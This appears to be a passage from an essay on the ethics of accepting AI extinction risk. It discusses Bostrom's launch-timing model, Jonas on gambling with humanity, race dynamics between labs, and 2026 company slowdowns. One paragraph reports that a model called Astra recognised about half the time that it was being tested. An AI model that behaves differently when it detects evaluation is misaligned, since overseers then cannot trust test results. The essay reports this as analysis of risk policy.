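How much earlier depends on who counts as worse off, and Bostrom gives no figure. The old could count as worse off because they have fewer years left, or the young because they have lived fewer so far. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived for less time gives someone a stronger claim. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a therapy that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He thinks their claims are equally strong, or that the twenty-year-old's may be stronger.

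Bostrom also considers the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer is no great benefit. If this were right, the old would have little to gain from a launch and the young would have a normal life to lose, so the best delay would be much longer. He replies that old age seems to offer little mainly because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which a superintelligence might remedy. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

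The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but someone can accept this and still give the child priority, because an eighty-year-old has already had the ordinary lifespan that a launch might take from a child. Bostrom distinguishes a view like this from the full cup in a footnote, but his hospital evidence doesn't count against it. Giving extra weight to the worse off could therefore lead to a later launch, if the young count as worse off because a disaster would end their lives so early.

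### Häggström's reply

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström was shocked that Bostrom had counted only people alive today, because Bostrom's earlier work helped found the movement to protect people in the far future. He calls Bostrom's promise to consider future generations later a "deniability clause". If critics attack the conclusions as reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only calculating what one perspective implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this calculation first, when the one that includes future generations might come too late. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

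In the forum discussion, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting perspective is correct, nor that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks its implications are worth studying because it may be one part of a more plausible view. When a critic complained that he should have stated such an important assumption up front, he asked whether it could be more up front than in the title, which ends with "Mundane Considerations for Existing People".

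Bostrom is right that he didn't hide the assumption. But in his conclusion he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that the analogy holds only if we ignore future generations. A politician who read only that page could easily take it as advice, which is what Häggström fears.

Häggström also doubts that the model represents what living people want. If you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he thinks they would reject 95%, 20% and even 1%. He considers launching the AI anyway, for their own good, an extreme form of paternalism.

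He offers no survey to support this, and a refusal at 1% would be surprising if people cared only about their own lives. Someone who turned down a 1% risk of death for 1,400 healthy years would have to think the extra 1,360 years were worth only about 1% as much as the 40 they already had. Some people may think so, because an ordinary life is enough for them. But many would probably refuse because they care about more than how long they live. A mother might take that risk with her own life but not with her children's lives and everything that could come after them.

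The forum critics made a similar point. One wrote that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. He added that AI might help people understand the world by explaining it better. He treated the wish for the world not to end as a matter for the analysis of extinction risk that he had set aside. That wish is the hardest of the three for his argument to accommodate, because living people can have it too, and one can therefore include it without counting anyone not yet born.

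### What earlier generations would have gambled

Another critic applied the same reasoning to our ancestors. Suppose that an alchemist in 1600 had an elixir with a 96% chance of killing everyone and a 4% chance of letting them live for 1,400 years. If people then had an average of 40 years left, the elixir would have raised that average to 56, so under the simple model they should have drunk it. If they had, we would very probably not exist. The critic concluded that no society should base its decisions on a view with this result.

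Bostrom replied that societies already decide on a narrower basis, since voters and governments care little about people in future millennia, or even about living people in other countries. The critic pointed to long-term policies on climate and nuclear waste storage, and predicted that almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe even if everyone alive had a happy life. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on today's citizens and leave large debts to later ones. Another participant quoted a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

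All of this is evidence that people give future generations less weight than themselves, but the critic's position doesn't require equal weight. As he said, caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

Even a modest concern for future generations changes the model's results considerably. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk today is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay for people now alive, considering only themselves, is eight months, and they would launch at a risk of about 19%. If they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy, they could wait almost eleven years, and the risk would fall to about 6%. Their life expectancy would still be about a thousand years.

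### Jonas on wagering humanity

The philosopher Hans Jonas would reject Bostrom's gamble even if most living people wanted it. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he accepts that we can't forbid all gambles with other people's interests, because almost everything we do involves one to some extent. But he denies that anyone may stake everything others have to improve their situation. He argues that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil, so only averting such an evil could justify so large a stake. For example, a leader might risk her country's destruction to save it from enslavement, but not to make it rich.

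Jonas is even more cautious when humanity itself is at stake. He thinks an individual's right to end his own life is debatable, but that humanity has no right to end its existence. It is therefore doubtful that he would let anyone gamble with that existence, even to avert the worst.

Bostrom could answer that death is the worst thing that can happen to most people and that everyone now alive faces it. If so, the launch would be an attempt to avert the greatest evil, and under Jonas's distinction a desperate gamble to avert ordinary mortality might be permissible.

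But this answer treats each living person and humanity as the same patient. The man with heart disease has the fatal condition and also bears the risk of the operation. With AI, each living person has a fatal condition, but humanity doesn't, because new people are born as others die. The launch would put both living people and humanity at risk in order to cure only the living people. Humanity has survived the deaths of all its earlier members, so a cure for ageing would be an improvement for humanity but isn't necessary for its survival, however much the cure meant to each person who received it.

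Jonas also doubted that abolishing death would be good, since a world where nobody died would have little room for children. Someone who disagrees, and would love to live for 1,400 years, can still accept the line he draws, because she can admit that the human race will not end if she dies sooner.

The surgery analogy would fit much better if humanity were dying too. Suppose a disease had left everyone infertile and only a superintelligence could find a cure in time. Refusing to launch would then lead to extinction, as would the worst result of launching, so even a large risk might be worth taking. Bostrom makes a similar claim when he argues that a superintelligence could protect civilisation from war and new biological weapons. Jonas's distinction would allow that argument, but it depends, like Aaronson's defence of a 2% risk, on how far AI would reduce the other dangers to humanity, and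 the 97% threshold doesn't measure that.

As an absolute rule, Jonas's position is too strict. If a launch carried a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction and would otherwise cure ageing, it would be hard to justify letting 170,000 people a day die to spare humanity that risk. A moderate version could let living people accept a tiny risk to humanity for an enormous benefit to themselves. It would still forbid the launch that is optimal in Bostrom's model, which comes after nine years of waiting and carries a 19% risk.

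## Is the risk optional if another developer would take it?

A company could agree with Jonas that humanity doesn't need the gamble and still release its system, arguing that a rival would soon release a similar one. It would be claiming that it never had a choice between a risky world and a safe one.

Anthropic reasons this way. In a passage quoted by kouteiheika on the forum Hacker News, the company calls its work a "calculated bet" and says that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the field to developers who care less about safety. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November he said he helped found Anthropic because he believed it could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be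 "if we didn't exist".

If the danger were coming regardless, in the strict sense that nothing could change it, a careful company couldn't reduce it. Anthropic must therefore believe that some of the risk is avoidable, and that it can avoid more of that risk by building AI than by abstaining.

### One company, or all of them

Imagine two companies quarrying stone at the foot of a dam. If either keeps digging, the dam will burst and drown the town below. Each can truthfully tell the town that stopping alone would make nobody safer, because the other would still be digging. But the companies can't truthfully say this together, because the dam would hold if both stopped.

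The two companies can prevent the flood only by acting together. If an earthquake were about to break the dam instead, nobody could prevent the flood, and the townspeople could only decide who would get a place in the boats. AI is more like the quarry, because the danger comes from people who could all stop.

Developers may still find it very hard to stop. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. So even if all companies agree that a slowdown would make AI safer, none wants to slow down first.

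The table gives invented values for how good each outcome is for one company, with 4 as the best.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 1 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to the company and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing down is better when *p* is more than one half. Two companies that both want a slowdown will therefore race if each thinks the other will probably race.

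The company's choice depends a lot on the prize for racing alone. If it were worth 3.8 instead of 3, the company would have to be at least 83% sure that its rival would slow down before doing so itself. If it were worth more than 4, the company would race whatever it expected its rival to do, although both companies would still prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. They would then need someone who could punish whoever broke an agreement to slow down, whereas in the case shown in the table they only need good evidence about each other's behaviour.

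The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models the race in a similar way. The model's four parameters are the size of the winner's advantage, the gap between the racers' capabilities, how bad losing control of AI would be, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Depending on these, both sides pause, both race, both want to pause but fear being cheated ("Trust"), or the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it ("Subversion"). The article presents Amodei's September essay as a response to Subversion, since he wants to slow down American companies while using export controls to keep advanced chips from China. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips.

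### Ten per cent, twelve or eight

Suppose a company's rivals will create a 10% risk of extinction even if it stays out. If the company joins them, it might raise the total to 12% by adding another dangerous system and pushing the others to work faster. It might instead lower the total to 8% if the others copy its safety methods.

If joining raises the risk from 10% to 12%, the company creates the extra two percentage points, which amount to 160 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. It can't justify that increase by pointing to the 10% it couldn't avoid, any more than a driver can justify speeding by pointing out that the road was already dangerous. It needs some other reason, such as a large benefit that its rivals wouldn't provide.

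Even the unavoidable 10% may consist of risks that other companies could avoid. Suppose six identical companies each add two percentage points to the total risk. Each can truthfully say that its rivals will create a 10% risk whatever it does and that its own share is small. But the whole 12% would disappear if all six stopped.

If joining lowers the risk from 10% to 8%, the company has a much better case for doing so. Everyone's chance of survival rises by two percentage points, which is the kind of reason ex ante contractualists look for. Because the company can avoid two points of the original 10% risk by joining, it would also need to justify staying out.

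The company might still create some danger of its own. Its system could carry a 3% risk while its example reduced its rivals' risk from 10% to 5%, for a total of just under 8%. The 3% will matter to people who think it is worse to cause a harm than to let one happen. But the same eight billion people face the added danger and benefit from the larger reduction, so the company isn't sacrificing some people for others.

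A company that expects joining to lower the risk should also compare it with other ways of helping. If the company could bring the total risk down to 7% by designing safety tests for its rivals, without building a powerful system itself, then joining instead would make the risk one percentage point higher than that. The company also has to allow for being wrong. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that joining will lower the risk to 8% and a 40% chance that joining will raise it to 12%, it should expect a total risk of 9.6%, which is only slightly better than staying out.

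There is some evidence for the hopeful estimate. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top". When recruits join because of one of the company's safety practices, he says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that when Anthropic promised in September to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

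But Amodei admits that being ahead also "accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He also thinks the evaluators aren't getting everything the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Rivals do seem to copy Anthropic's safety practices, but nobody has measured how much faster they build because Anthropic is competing with them. Anthropic needs to know the size of both effects to tell whether it is in the 8% case or the 12% case, and it has a strong financial interest in the answer.

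### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers discussed this excuse long before anyone applied it to AI. The classic treatment, Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), begins with a scientist who develops chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country didn't do this research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't.

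The excuse is especially awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains that consequentialists can condemn an act only if it makes a difference. If enough people act the same way, the results may be terrible even though no single act changes anything. Consequentialism then seems to fail by its own standards, because consequentialists can't condemn any of the acts that together produced the bad result. Taliaferro (2017) similarly says that if nobody can prevent an injury, a utilitarian may regard it as an open question who causes it.

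The question is quicker to answer under other moral theories. A hired killer can't justify the killing by proving that his client had another killer waiting. The victim had a claim against him not to be killed, and he violated it. Most people would accept this even if the second killer had been certain to succeed.

The answer is less clear when taking part saves lives. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of lecture notes on Glover, mentions Bernard Williams's example of Jim, who must either shoot one villager or let a captain shoot that villager and nineteen others. Many people think Jim should shoot, although doing so would be terrible. A company would be like Jim if it really lowered the total risk from 10% to 8%, but if the risk stayed at 10%, the company would be like the weapons scientist.

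Glover also gives reasons to doubt that an act makes no difference, one of which he calls a spiral. In the example in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), supporters of a party that always loses stay at home because voting seems pointless, so the party does worse and even fewer of them vote next time. Similarly, each AI company that gives up on caution because others have done so lowers the remaining companies' estimate of *p* in the table above, which gives them another reason to do the same.

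Refusing can start a spiral in the other direction. Glover writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, the researcher who accused the leading laboratories of gambling with our lives, left Anthropic. Anthropic could presumably hire someone else to do his work, so his resignation might have seemed pointless. But Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that safety concerns went mainstream after it, and Amodei's call for a slower pace came within days. Coxon probably made some difference, but we can't tell how much, because the summer's hacking incidents would have worried people anyway.

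Another reply to the excuse appeals to fairness. Someone who stops helping to push a car makes the others push harder. Glover contrasts this with not voting, which places no extra burden on anyone. But people who care about fairness can say that leaving one's share to others is wrong even when the others don't suffer for it. This reply would apply to a company that kept racing after its rivals had agreed to slow down. It is weaker while everyone is racing, because no company is taking advantage of another's restraint.

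The weapons scientist is also easier to replace than an AI company. If he turns the job down, his laboratory will hire someone else and have as many scientists as before. If a leading AI company closes, a new company won't necessarily take its place, and its rivals will have one fewer competitor to stay ahead of. They might still build a similar system, but later, which would give people time to find out what is wrong with such systems. That delay would make "someone else will do it" a much weaker excuse for the company than for the scientist.

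### Slowing down alone in 2026

We can compare these arguments with events in 2026, when several companies said they wanted to slow down and some briefly did. In July, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own. Amodei was among them, as were OpenAI's chief scientist and several senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*), but they didn't ask for a pause. Some signed with doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good,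 but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

OpenAI has paused some of its work more than once. 80,000 Hours reports that the company stopped its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. Astra's testers found that it recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and they told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether it was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. In September the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

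On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He says that no incident prompted the delay, and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to working on safety and related tasks, and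 is moving more than 100 other employees.

These pauses show that a company can slow down alone for weeks without collapsing. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay was reported, although Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. It also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't verify the delay.

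However, a company that slows down alone may not achieve much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over AI research, postponing full automation of that research by about two weeks. If the government made every company wait 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes, full automation would come about two months later. These figures come from an uncertain model, but they fit the idea that one company cannot avoid most of the risk and that several companies together could avoid more of it.

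Companies have also tried making their restraint depend on what their rivals do. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules so that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones. One careless company could therefore give others a reason to be less careful. Anthropic, by contrast, pledged in June 2026 to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismisses this as a pledge the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would refuse. That criticism is fair when only one company makes the pledge, but if every company made it and could check what the others were doing, they would all have to slow down.

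AI developers can't currently check what their rivals are doing. OpenAI said on 30 November that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the nuclear test ban treaty of 1963, which left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks just like one where an AI is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could help, which is why Amodei treats them as the key to verifying any agreement to slow down. OpenAI has also decided to publish its progress on a measure of how well its models predict text, so that others can see how fast it is moving.

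### What governments could change

An agreement between the companies might be illegal. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), courts could treat it as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which would raise serious problems under American antitrust law. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, so the companies may need the government's help. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging a deal of this kind.

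Smaller companies object too. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute whose model he estimates is about six months behind the leaders, told NPR that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever had the strongest model dominate the market. Nick Frosst of the Canadian company Cohere said that a "privately coordinated slowdown" would lock in the advantage of a few large laboratories. These are good reasons to prefer a public law with fair rules to a private deal. But they are about the disadvantages of avoiding the risk, and a company that finds those disadvantages too great should say so instead of claiming that the risk is unavoidable.

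The American government could require every company in the country to slow down, which no single company can do. President Trump has opposed this. According to NPR, he wrote that China was the only one happy about a slowdown. He has also said that "whoever wins AI, wins". People who believe this place a very high value on the prize for racing alone, which makes any agreement harder to reach. China's state-run Global Times accused Amodei of trying to "curb China's AI development", Alberto reports. This reaction isn't surprising, since Amodei wants to restrict China's supply of chips.

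There has still been some cooperation. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, and an accord at the White House recommended steps similar to his proposal for independent evaluators. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, wants the two countries to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can ensure that AI stays under human control.

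If Amodei is right that Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind, an American slowdown could postpone some of the danger even if China didn't join. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are needed, and therefore probably international coordination. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume development only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Under this approach, governments would find out whether the risk is unavoidable by trying to avoid it, something they had barely attempted as of 2026.

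It also matters what the companies would do if everyone else agreed to stop. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first depends on what rivals do. thezvi would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would, he should be working for one, and his proposal for coordination with China may be a start. If he would not, he thinks the gamble is worth taking for its own sake. He would then have to defend it by its benefits and safety, because he could not call it unavoidable.

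OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a post that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (People Matters, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*). In the same post, they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). They gave scientific discovery, new treatments for diseases and national security as examples of what AI is already doing. Most of these would be reasons to build AI even if no rival existed.

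### Sharing a risk and adding to it

But suppose the race argument is right, and nothing a company or government could do would bring the risk below 10%. People would have good reason to share that burden fairly. If a ship has a leak that nobody can repair, the passengers should draw lots for the places in the lifeboat, but the leak doesn't entitle any of them to drill another hole. Similarly, a company that raises the risk from 10% to 12% is adding avoidable risk, which the case for sharing the unavoidable 10% doesn't justify.

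A company that lowers the risk from 10% to 8% is more like a passenger who blocks part of the leak. He is right to do so because less water comes in, and he doesn't need a lottery to justify it.

A lottery could do little to share out the 10% risk itself, because an all-or-nothing risk falls on everyone anyway, but it might have a place in an agreement to slow down. If governments allowed only three large training runs a year and five equally careful companies applied, officials could draw lots for the permits, which would also give smaller companies a chance against the leaders. The draw would be a fair way to choose among the five, but the governments would still have to explain to everyone else why they allowed three runs instead of none.
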